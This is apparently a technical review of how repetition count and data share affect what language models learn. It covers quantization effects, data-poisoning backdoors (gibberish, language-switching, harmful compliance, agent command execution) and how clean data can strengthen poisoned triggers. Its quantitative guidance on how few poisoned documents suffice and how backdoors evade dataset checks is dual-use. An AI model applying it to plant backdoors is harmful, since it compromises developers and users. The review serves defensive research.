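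The researchers trained the same models with 16-bit and with simulated 4-bit arithmetic, on the same data in the same order. In one setting, the models saw only biographies. In the other, biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2% of a billion tokens of mostly web text. For each level of recall between 20% and 80%, they calculated the ratio between the numbers of exposures the 16-bit and 4-bit versions needed, then averaged the ratios.

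This gave ratios of 1.32 for biographies alone (95% interval 1.16 to 1.50) and 1.52 in web text (1.35 to 1.71). In web text, a level of recall that took 40 exposures with 16-bit arithmetic took about 61 with 4-bit. Part of the difference arises during the test, because the 4-bit model also rounds its numbers when it answers. When the researchers tested both models with 16-bit arithmetic, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

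The 4-bit models also had slightly higher loss, so they may have been a little behind in everything. To check, Lu and Zhang compared each one with an earlier checkpoint of the 16-bit model with the same loss. The ratio was still 1.25 for biographies alone and 1.22 in web text. The web text figure is less certain because it dropped to 1.11, with an interval that included 1, when the test used 16-bit arithmetic.

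The study includes a short proof that such a delay has little effect on the average loss. Let *x* be the base-2 logarithm of a fact's number of exposures, so that *x* = 3 means eight exposures, and let *L*(*x*) be the 16-bit model's loss on facts with that many exposures. If the 4-bit model always needs 2<sup>δ</sup> times as many exposures to reach the same loss, its loss is *L*(*x* − δ).

Now let *q*(*x*) be the fraction of facts with a given *x*. If the test text repeats facts in the same proportions as the training text, a fact with 2<sup>*x*</sup> exposures carries a weight of 2<sup>*x*</sup> in the average. The increase in average loss on the facts is therefore

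Δ*L* = Σ *q*(*x*) 2<sup>*x*</sup> [*L*(*x* − δ) − *L*(*x*)] / Σ *q*(*x*) 2<sup>*x*</sup>.

The expression in square brackets is the loss that the delay adds for facts of a given frequency. By the mean value theorem, it equals δ times the steepness of the learning curve at some point between *x* − δ and *x*. Frequent facts have most of the weight, but the curve is nearly flat once the model has learned them, so the delay adds almost no loss. Rare facts are still on the steep part of the curve but have very little weight.

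With nine equal groups, facts seen 256 times make up 256 of every 511 occurrences, and facts seen once make up 1. If the loss on the once-seen facts rose by 1, the average loss would rise by only 0.002.

The measurements match this. In the runs with only biographies, 4-bit arithmetic raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 on facts seen one to four times and by at most 0.07 on facts seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 when all facts counted equally, but only 0.04 when they were weighted by frequency. Total loss also counts the words that every biography shares, so it rose by only 0.5%. The loss on web text did not include these facts, because the test text contained none of the inserted biographies.

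The proof assumes that every fact is delayed by the same factor. This was roughly true, though for biographies alone the ratio fell from 1.38 at 30% recall to 1.26 at 70%. The proof doesn't depend on 4-bit arithmetic, so it applies to anything that slows learning by a constant factor. If diluting a corpus had that effect on rare facts, a developer who watched only the average loss could miss it. But while a fact's small share of the loss makes a delay hard to see, this doesn't show that a small share causes a delay.

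### Where the extra exposures come from

The previous section gave a formula in which noisier gradients make Adam take smaller steps, so each exposure has less effect. If this fully explained the penalty from 4-bit training, raising the learning rate should remove it. When Lu and Zhang raised the rate by the amount calculated from their formula, the penalty was still 0.99 times its earlier value.

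A controlled test separated two effects of noise by adding noise twice as large as the error from 4-bit rounding. When the noise affected only the number Adam divides by, training behaved much as it would with a lower learning rate, and the harm faded as training went on. When the noise also entered the update itself, the harm was larger and lasted to the end. Noise in the update accounted for about two thirds of the total harm, with a wide interval of 38% to 91%. The formula therefore covers only the smaller part of the harm in this test.

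Fixes that improved the loss helped less with learning facts. An adapted version of the training recipe published by the chipmaker Nvidia closed 60% of the gap in loss but removed only 42% of the extra exposures needed to learn a fact, measured on a logarithmic scale. When training switched to 16-bit arithmetic for its last fifth, facts seen only before the switch kept their full deficit, and facts seen only after it still had about half. The earlier training seems to have left the model less able to learn new facts, perhaps because shared mechanisms for recalling facts had developed late.

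The models were small, with at most 96.6 million parameters, and the questions used wording from the training templates. The results therefore don't show how many exposures a fact needs before a model can answer a question in unfamiliar words.

In the study, the learning curve was steepest at about 2 to 4 exposures when models saw only biographies, and at about 32 in web text, where facts seen eight times or fewer were rarely learned. The web-text runs were about 15 times as long. The share hypothesis predicts that the required count will rise roughly in proportion to the amount of data, as it did here. But the surrounding text, the vocabulary and the number of people also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to share alone.

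### Which results separate count from share

Most of these experiments varied the number of exposures within a corpus of fixed size:

| Study | How the count varied | What happened to the share |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Natural duplicates in one corpus | Rose with the count |
| *Positional Fragility in LLMs* | Different numbers of inserted copies | Rose with the count |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Natural mentions in Wikipedia | Rose with the count |
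| Lu and Zhang | 1 to 256 biographies per person | Rose with the count |
| Tirumala and colleagues | More passes through the same dataset | Stayed the same |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Longer training on biographies alone | Stayed the same |

Better results for more frequent text or facts fit both hypotheses when their share of the data rose with their exposure count. This also applies to the Reddit links in GPT-2.

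The experiments that kept the share constant are more informative. Models learned more when they made more passes through the same Wikipedia text or trained longer on only biographies, even though each pattern's share of the data stayed the same. Share alone therefore can't determine what a model learns. These results don't establish the count hypothesis either, because none of the experiments diluted the patterns with other data. Testing that hypothesis requires a design like *Hubble*'s, which inserts the same texts into corpora of different sizes.

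### Why larger models might need fewer exposures

The advantage of larger models appeared when different sizes trained on the same data, so it can't come from a difference in count or share. Most of it must come from having trained on the passages, rather than from larger models being better at predicting text in general. Better general prediction would also help larger models complete passages they hadn't seen, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did little better than smaller ones.

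General skill may still give larger models a head start. In the book experiment, perplexity after one exposure was 16.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 26.0 for the 1-billion-parameter model. But the larger model gained more from further exposures. Its loss per token, calculated from perplexity, fell by about 1.5 between one exposure and eight, while the smaller model's fell by about 0.7.

Tirumala and colleagues found that two other explanations, overfitting and differences in learning rate, don't fully explain larger models' advantage. Larger models had generally memorized more even before they began to overfit, which is when predictions on new text start to get worse. They also needed fewer passes when every model used the same learning rate. The book results are consistent with this, since the largest model in that experiment had both the lowest learning rate and the lowest threshold.

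Larger models may also forget less between exposures. Tirumala and colleagues trained models once on unfamiliar text, then resumed training on the original data. Accuracy on the unfamiliar text fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models. The researchers interpreted this as better retention. However, their measure counts any correctly predicted token, and a larger model would predict more of the text correctly even if it had completely forgotten the exposure. Subtracting each model's accuracy before the exposure would better measure what it retained.

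Larger models may also have more room, so that new patterns interfere less with old ones. This fits the simulations in the previous section, in which training on frequent skills disrupted rare ones when parameters were scarce. It fits the Wikipedia results less well, because extra parameters should have helped with rare facts if the smaller models had run out of room, but they mostly helped with frequent ones. Gottesman and colleagues compared their largest model with a similarly sized OLMo 2 model trained on far more data. The OLMo model answered 13.9% of the questions correctly and theirs answered 7.4%, mostly because theirs failed on rare facts. A model with 1 billion parameters evidently had room for more rare facts than theirs had learned.

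The evidence rules out some simple explanations but doesn't establish one, and Tirumala and colleagues left the question open. We can still use the size of the effect to roughly estimate how much dilution it could offset across compute-optimal models. In the book experiment, a model eight times larger needed about a quarter as many exposures, so the required count scaled roughly as model size to the power of −2/3. Compute-optimal training would also have made the corpus eight times larger. If dilution raised the required count in proportion to *D*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *D* is the size of the corpus, the two effects would cancel, and models of every size would need the same number of exposures. However, the exponent comes from rough thresholds for verbatim recall and could be quite different for facts or backdoors.

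## Does the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stay constant as data grows?

Early research on poisoned pretraining data assumed the share hypothesis. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) modeled an attacker who controls 0.1% of the corpus, or 1 billion tokens in every trillion. They considered this realistic because an earlier study had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their dataset. By these figures, an attacker could alter about 0.27% of the training data.

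Zhang and colleagues planted four unwanted behaviours in language models, three of them backdoors, and then trained the models further to act as helpful and harmless chatbots. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the behaviours survived the further training, but a backdoor meant to bypass safety training did not. They also tested smaller shares for the simplest backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish. It clearly survived at 0.001%, the second-lowest share.

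The models ranged from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, but all of them trained on 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.001% was therefore always 1 million tokens, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker would have to match the share or the count in a larger corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens under the share hypothesis, but still 1 million under the count hypothesis.

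### 250 documents at four model sizes

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor with fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on compute-optimal amounts of data, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data, which brought the total to 24 configurations. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, making 72 models, and tested every model on 300 ordinary passages.

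The backdoor never took hold with 100 documents, and it worked at every model size with 250 or 500. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, well over the threshold of 50. Charts published by the AI company Anthropic, which took part in the research, also show roughly when each compute-optimal model began to respond to the trigger:

| Model size | Poisoned documents in corpus | Training completed when response began | Poisoned documents seen by then | Rise in perplexity late in training |
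|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 250 | 75% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 250 | 45% | about 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 and 13 billion | 250 | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| All four sizes | 500 | 20–25% | 100–125 | 355–460 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that poisoned documents must make up a fixed share of the training data to create a backdoor. The attack failed on the smallest model with 100 poisoned documents, which were 0.0014% of its training tokens, but succeeded on the largest model with 250, which were only 0.00016%.

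But these results don't show that the required count is exactly constant. The experiments tested only three widely spaced counts, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. It could be up to 2.5 times as high in the largest of these corpora as in the smallest without changing which runs succeeded. The largest corpus is almost 22 times the size of the smallest, so a required count that grew in proportion to *D*<sup>0.3</sup> would also fit.

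The learning curves show signs of a small dilution effect in the smallest model. It began to respond after 100 to 125 poisoned documents when its corpus contained 500, but only after about 190 when its corpus contained 250, with twice as much other text between them. The learning rate may explain part of this gap, because developers usually lower it during training and the model with 250 documents responded much later in its run.

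### The same model on four times as much data

The runs at half and double the compute-optimal amount carry the most weight, because they separate corpus size from model size. For each model, we can compare a run that failed in the smallest corpus with one that succeeded in the largest:

| Model size | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion tokens | 100 | 0.0028% | Failed |
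| 600 million | 24 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0018% | Succeeded |
| 2 billion | 20 billion tokens | 100 | 0.00084% | Failed |
| 2 billion | 80 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00053% | Succeeded |

For both models, the backdoor failed at one share and succeeded at a smaller one, so a fixed share threshold can't explain the results.

The models with more data had also trained for longer, which might have made them quicker to learn something new, but another experiment by Souly and colleagues makes this less likely. They took versions of Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training. They trained each version on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. With the same learning rate, all three versions had learned the backdoor after four batches. This experiment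 doesn't test dilution, however, because no ordinary text came between the poisoned batches.

We can also estimate a limit on how fast the required count might grow. If the count is proportional to *D*<sup>*a*</sup>, a corpus four times as large needs 4<sup>*a*</sup> times as many poisoned documents. The successes and failures show that the smallest corpus needed more than 100 documents and the largest needed at most 250, so 4<sup>*a*</sup> is less than 2.5 and *a* is less than about 0.66.

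The learning curves give a tighter limit on *a*. In all three corpora, the 600-million-parameter model began to respond after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the 2-billion-parameter model after about 100 to 200. If the smallest corpus was always at the bottom of these ranges and the largest at the top, the required count grew by factors of about 1.7 and 2, which would make *a* about 0.37 and 0.5. Anthropic's charts show no clear increase with corpus size, so the true value is probably lower and could be zero.

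This limits how much of the result could come from larger models cancelling out the effect of dilution. In the earlier experiment on verbatim recall, larger models' advantage was enough to offset a required count that grew as *D*<sup>2/3</sup>. Growth that steep would have raised the required count by a factor of 2.5 over a fourfold increase in data, which is more than is consistent with the learning curves. If the two effects cancel out for this backdoor, both must be fairly weak.

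Still, a fourfold change is small compared with the differences between real training runs, and even slightly smaller than the fivefold change in *Hubble*.

### How many poisoned examples share a batch

Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of poisoning rates by resuming Pythia's training from the halfway point. In one set of 300-step runs, they poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the examples with the German-switching backdoor. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. A run at the lowest rate had to process 50 times as much text as a run at the highest rate to see the same number of poisoned examples.

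But even the lowest poisoning rate put an average of about one poisoned example in each of Pythia's 1,024-example batches. In the largest corpus, by contrast, poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart, enough to fill nearly 500 such batches. The experiment shows that poisoning rate matters little when exposures are frequent, which gives the model much less time to forget between them.

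The researchers also varied how they packed the poisoned examples into batches. Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Their frequency had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed for the backdoor. When each poisoned batch contained more poison, the backdoor required more poisoned examples in total but slightly fewer steps.

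Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. A batch produces only one update, however many poisoned examples it contains. Adam may strengthen this effect, since its updates don't grow in proportion to the gradient.

If the model always needed 20 such steps, for instance, it would need about 2,000 poisoned examples at a density of 10% and about 10,000 at 50%. The results fell between this prediction and a fixed number of examples. The explanation is still a hypothesis, which the researchers left for future work.

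In the main experiment, the poisoned documents were so rare that nearly every one would have been in a separate batch. The number of poisoned documents was therefore almost the same as the number of training steps that included one, so the experiment can't show which of the two determines whether the model learns the backdoor. The distinction would matter only if an attacker's documents arrived in clusters, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

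### What further clean training removes

Souly and colleagues measured how quickly a model forgets a backdoor. They took Pythia models whose language-switching backdoor worked almost every time and trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly.

How fast the success rate fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers tested only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining. The success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

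Slow forgetting would explain why gaps of up to a billion tokens did little harm in the main experiment. But the decay tests started with backdoors that the model had already learned almost perfectly from closely spaced examples. In a diluted corpus, the model has to retain what it learned from a single poisoned document until it sees the next one, and a partly learned association may fade faster than a complete one.

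### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It takes far less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little as the clean data grew.

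The clean data consisted of harmless instructions. For every poisoned example, the researchers included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The number of refusals rose with the number of poisoned examples, not with the size of the dataset, and half of all harmful requests in the training data were followed by a harmful answer. The experiment shows that adding harmless instructions barely weakens the backdoor, but leaves open whether adding many more refusals would weaken it.

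The researchers repeated the language-switching experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The required number therefore grew by a factor of at most 1.8 (from 50 to 90) while the data grew by a factor of 100, so *a* is at most about 0.13. This is the tightest limit from any of their experiments, although most of the results for the largest dataset come from a single run each.

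Changing the learning rate had a bigger effect than adding clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A figure such as 250 documents therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the backdoor.

To summarize the trend, Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple equations to fit data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with *n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *D* examples, it found

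success rate = (2/*D*)<sup>0.9<sup>*n*</sup></sup>.

Solving for the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a success rate *s* gives

*n* = ln[ln(*D*/2) / ln(1/*s*)] / ln(1/0.9).

The dataset size *D* appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on *n*. For a success rate of 80%, increasing *D* from 1,000 to 100,000 raises *n* by only about 17%. The equation for Pythia's pretraining didn't include *D*. But the researchers caution that many other equations would fit about as well over the range they tested, so neither is a safe guide to much larger datasets.

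*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a different backdoor in 161 fine-tuning runs and found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, predicted the attack's success.

The strongest evidence against a constant count comes from changing the order of the data. In most of their fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples randomly with the clean ones, and this worked best. When they put all the poisoned examples first, clean fine-tuning gradually removed the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

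Twenty poisoned examples were enough to leave a backdoor when they came first in training, but not when they came last, though 100 still worked there. It also took fewer poisoned examples at the end of a dataset of 1,000 than at the end of one of 10,000. Training on clean data first apparently made the backdoor harder to learn.

The researchers say they have no good explanation for this result, which also differs from the Pythia result, where about four times as much earlier training made no difference. This may be because Pythia's extra training was more of the same varied pretraining text, while Llama's was a narrow set of instructions that may have settled the model into one way of responding.

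### Are larger models easier to poison?

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used the same 100 poisoned examples to make models of different sizes misclassify text. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the one with 770 million.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. The poisoned datasets contained 25 to 100 harmful examples (0.5% to 2%). Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour in two of the three tests, answering dangerous requests and expressing a political bias. In the third, a backdoor that made models write insecure code, the trend was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant (p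 = 0.13).

One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because its smallest version is unusually vulnerable, not because its larger versions are unusually robust. They also note that larger models may lose their safety training more easily for reasons unrelated to how efficiently they learn.

Neither study varied the amount of clean data, so neither can separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. Both do provide evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to some kinds of poisoning. The evidence from pretraining was more mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to a backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks.

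### Harder behaviours and complete training pipelines

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and Anthropic cautioned in its summary that the pattern might not hold for more complex behaviours or larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder case, a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and put each through several stages of clean post-training. They counted a test prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

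With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at every size. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the final success rate was still no higher than 1.4%.

Hu and colleagues also tried 50,000 documents, using one of their two kinds of trigger and a corpus of a different size for each model:

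| Model size | Corpus | Share of tokens | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

If a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned documents, results should be similar in each row, unless model size matters. If it requires a minimum share of the data, success should fall as the corpus grows. Neither hypothesis predicts the peak in the middle, which may be due to chance, since each row comes from a single run.

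Other runs by Hu and colleagues show how much chance can affect the results. They trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, about ten times as many poisoned documents as in the table and four times the share. The success rates ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, all lower than in the single run with less poison. With this much variation, the experiment can't settle whether the required count is constant for the harder backdoor, but it does show that 250 documents isn't enough in every case.

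The effect of model size was clearer. With poison at 0.1% of the same 100-billion-token corpus, the average success rate rose from 2.1% in the smallest model to 4.0% in the middle one and 10.5% in the largest. With the other kind of trigger, it rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and 92.7%. Count and share were the same for all three models, so neither can explain the increase. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

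*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite, using poisoned text without a trigger to make models favour one of two named things. Before fine-tuning, the effect was roughly the same in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Whether larger models retain more of the effect may therefore depend on the behaviour or on the fine-tuning data.

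The 250-document result is little evidence about whether a backdoor survives post-training, because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining and didn't put those models through realistic post-training. They tried a simplified version on models with the language-switching backdoor, teaching them to answer German questions in English as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. An attacker may therefore need more documents to affect a finished product than to affect a newly pretrained model. When 250 documents failed in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the models may never have learned the backdoor, or post-training may have removed it.

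Poison can also damage a model's general quality, and researchers usually describe this damage in terms of the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. Each poisoned model had the same token budget as its clean counterpart, so a larger share also meant a larger count, and count could still explain the result. There is reason to expect share to matter more here than for a backdoor, though, because corrupted text competes with clean text over the same predictions, whereas a rare trigger hardly ever appears in the clean data.

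## How does the surrounding data change what a fixed number of examples teaches?

Adding clean text to a corpus can affect a pattern differently depending on whether the new text contains the pattern's context, which is the words before the part a model has to predict. The conditional share of a continuation is the fraction of training examples with a given context that continue that way. If 250 documents out of 250 million contain an invented phrase followed by gibberish, they make up a millionth of the corpus, but gibberish has a conditional share of 100% if the phrase occurs nowhere else.

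### The best prediction in a single context

Suppose that examples with a certain context make up a share *p* of the data, and that a fraction *q* of them have an altered continuation. If the model gives that continuation a probability *y*, these examples contribute

*p* [−*q* ln *y* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *y*)]

to the expected loss. The derivative with respect to *y* is zero when *q*/*y* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *y*), which gives *y* = *q*. The overall share *p* multiplies the whole expression, so it cancels out. It affects how strongly an average training step pulls the model towards the best prediction, but the best prediction itself depends only on the conditional share.

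*LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result for any number of possible continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) also separates the two quantities. It describes a training set as a list of distinct contexts, each with its own frequency and next-token distribution.

Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in which a phrase has an altered continuation. If the phrase occurs nowhere else, *q* is 100%, and training keeps pushing the probability of that continuation towards 1. If the corpus also contains a million ordinary uses of the phrase, *q* is about 0.025%. A model that matched the data exactly would produce the altered continuation about once in 4,000 attempts, or never if it always chose the most probable token.

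If the corpus grows tenfold with more text of the same kind, the invented phrase keeps its conditional share of 100% without any more documents from the attacker. The ordinary phrase then has 10 million clean uses, so the attacker needs 2,500 documents to keep its share at 0.025%. The count hypothesis is therefore more plausible for a trigger that never occurs in clean text, and the share hypothesis is more plausible for a pattern that competes with ordinary uses of the same words.

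A conditional share of 100% doesn't guarantee that the model learns the pattern. *LLM Biases* notes that a model can approach a probability of 1 but never reach it, because the scores it converts into probabilities would have to differ by an infinite amount. How close it gets still depends on the number of exposures and the training recipe.

The calculation also treats each context separately, as if the model kept a table with one row per context. Most long passages occur only once, so a real model has to combine examples whose contexts are only similar. An experiment on verbs shows how combining them can make examples compete even when their contexts differ.

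*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) tested whether BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, could choose between singular and plural verb forms. The researchers trained a new model for each of nine counts, from 1 to 10,000 occurrences of each form. When both forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the count rose. When they held one form's count constant and made the other form more common, errors on the first form increased.

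The subject of a sentence determines the correct verb form, so a model that had fully learned this rule would not be affected by how common the other form was. BERT apparently relied partly on how often each form of the verb appeared overall. A pattern's conditional share therefore depends on which parts of the context the model uses, and other training data can also change which parts it uses.

### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

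In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made a fixed set of poisoned examples more effective. Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for users named Michael. They kept only lists of integers, so the examples contained no German words.

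The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same model on these lists. A copy trained on only 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the resulting copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael, and never if it contained another name or no name.

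Each model made ten passes through its data, so it had 50,000 exposures to poisoned examples with or without the clean lists. Adding the clean lists lowered the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%. Neither the count hypothesis nor the share hypothesis predicts that this would strengthen the effect.

The same thing happened in two other experiments:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Result without clean data | Result with clean data |
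|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | 100,000 number lists | 0% German answers | 72.0% |
| 600 archaic bird names | 20,000 current bird names | 8.1% answers in a 19th-century persona | 71.9% |
| 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch | 9,000 correctly labelled digits without it | 9.8% of other patched digits misread as 7 | 60.5% |

In the second experiment, Clarke and colleagues took bird names from an 1838 book. Replies to Michael in the poisoned examples used names that have since fallen out of use, while replies to James or Alice in the clean examples used names that survive today. The model then answered Michael's questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century.

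The size of this effect is uncertain because the language model that graded the answers counted too many as showing the persona. A human rater checked 220 of those answers from the smaller Gemma model and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Most of the rest were fragments of archaic or historical language, which, like the persona, appeared only in answers to Michael.

The third experiment shows most clearly what went wrong without clean data. The researchers fine-tuned a small network that could already read handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time. But it also read 83.5% of the same digits as 7 without the patch, so it had mostly learned to connect the digits, not the patch, with the label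 7.

Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 corrected this. The network then associated the label with the patch and misclassified 60.5% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, although the training data included no patched images of those digits. Without the patch, it misclassified at most 0.3% of them. Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the backdoor's success rate to 6.2%, so the extra clean data strengthened the backdoor only when it showed the same digits as the poisoned images.

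### Ruling out the effect of longer training

Adding examples while keeping the number of passes constant also increases the number of training steps, which might explain the German result. Clarke and colleagues tested this by training a model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture required. It still never answered in German. They also trained a model on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones for 7,820 steps. At most 4.0% of its answers to Michael were in German, about the same as for names that never appeared in training.

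These controls cover only the two ends of the curve, so experiments with a fixed training length are stronger evidence. The researchers trained models on 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned fraction. German answers rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% with 30% poison, then fell back to 0% when every list was poisoned. In a second set of runs, German answers peaked at 35% poison and reached only 36.7% at 30% poison, so the exact location and height of the peak are uncertain.

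Bird names had a similar peak. With 5,000 examples in total, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 39% to 61% of answers to Michael when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, but in less than 5% when all of them were poisoned.

The digit experiment used 1,500 steps throughout, so adding clean images reduced the number of times the network trained on each poisoned image from about 38 to about 8. Total exposures to the poison fell from about 19,000 to about 4,000, and the poisoned share of the data also fell. The backdoor nevertheless became six times as effective on digits that were never poisoned.

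Another experiment used reward hacking, in which a model games the way its answers are scored instead of doing the task properly. The poisoned examples paired such answers with a prompt that asked for them. This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the behaviour from spreading to other prompts. With 970 poisoned examples, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. With 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate was 15.7% after the same number of training steps. Under a normal prompt, the rate didn't rise.

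A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that emerges when the dataset is mixed with similar clean data.

### Why contrast helps

In the German experiment, all 5,000 original examples contained a request for numbers and the name Michael. Each feature had a conditional share of 100%, meaning that every example with that feature came from the German-speaking model. The clean lists reduced the conditional share to 4.8% for requests for numbers but left it at 100% for Michael, so only the name was still a reliable sign of the trait.

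Clarke and colleagues formalize this with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalizing large weights. Let *u* be the amount of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and *v* the amount it attributes to the trigger. A poisoned example contains both features and has a target of 1, while a clean example contains only the task and has a target of 0. With *n*<sub>p</sub> poisoned examples and *n*<sub>c</sub> clean ones, the average solution minimizes

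*n*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *u* − *v*)² + *rn*<sub>c</sub>*u*² + *au*² + *cv*².

Here *r* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for an identical task. The last two terms are the penalty. The researchers assume that a network represents a whole task much more strongly than a single name, so it can attach the trait to the task with a smaller change in its weights. They illustrate this by setting *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500.

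Without clean data, the penalty is 50 for attributing the entire trait to the task and 1,500 for attributing it to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the best solution attributes about 96% of the trait to the task and 3% to the trigger. An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so almost none of the trait appears.

Adding 100,000 clean examples with *r* = 1 raises the cost of the task explanation from 50 to 100,050, because it now predicts the trait wrongly on every clean example. The trigger becomes the cheaper explanation. Solving for *v* gives

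*v* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *rn*<sub>c</sub>)].

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Fraction of the trait attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |

These fractions show why 100,000 poisoned examples can fail where 5,000 succeed with the help of clean data. They aren't predicted rates of German answers, since the regression assumes only that the rate rises with *v*.

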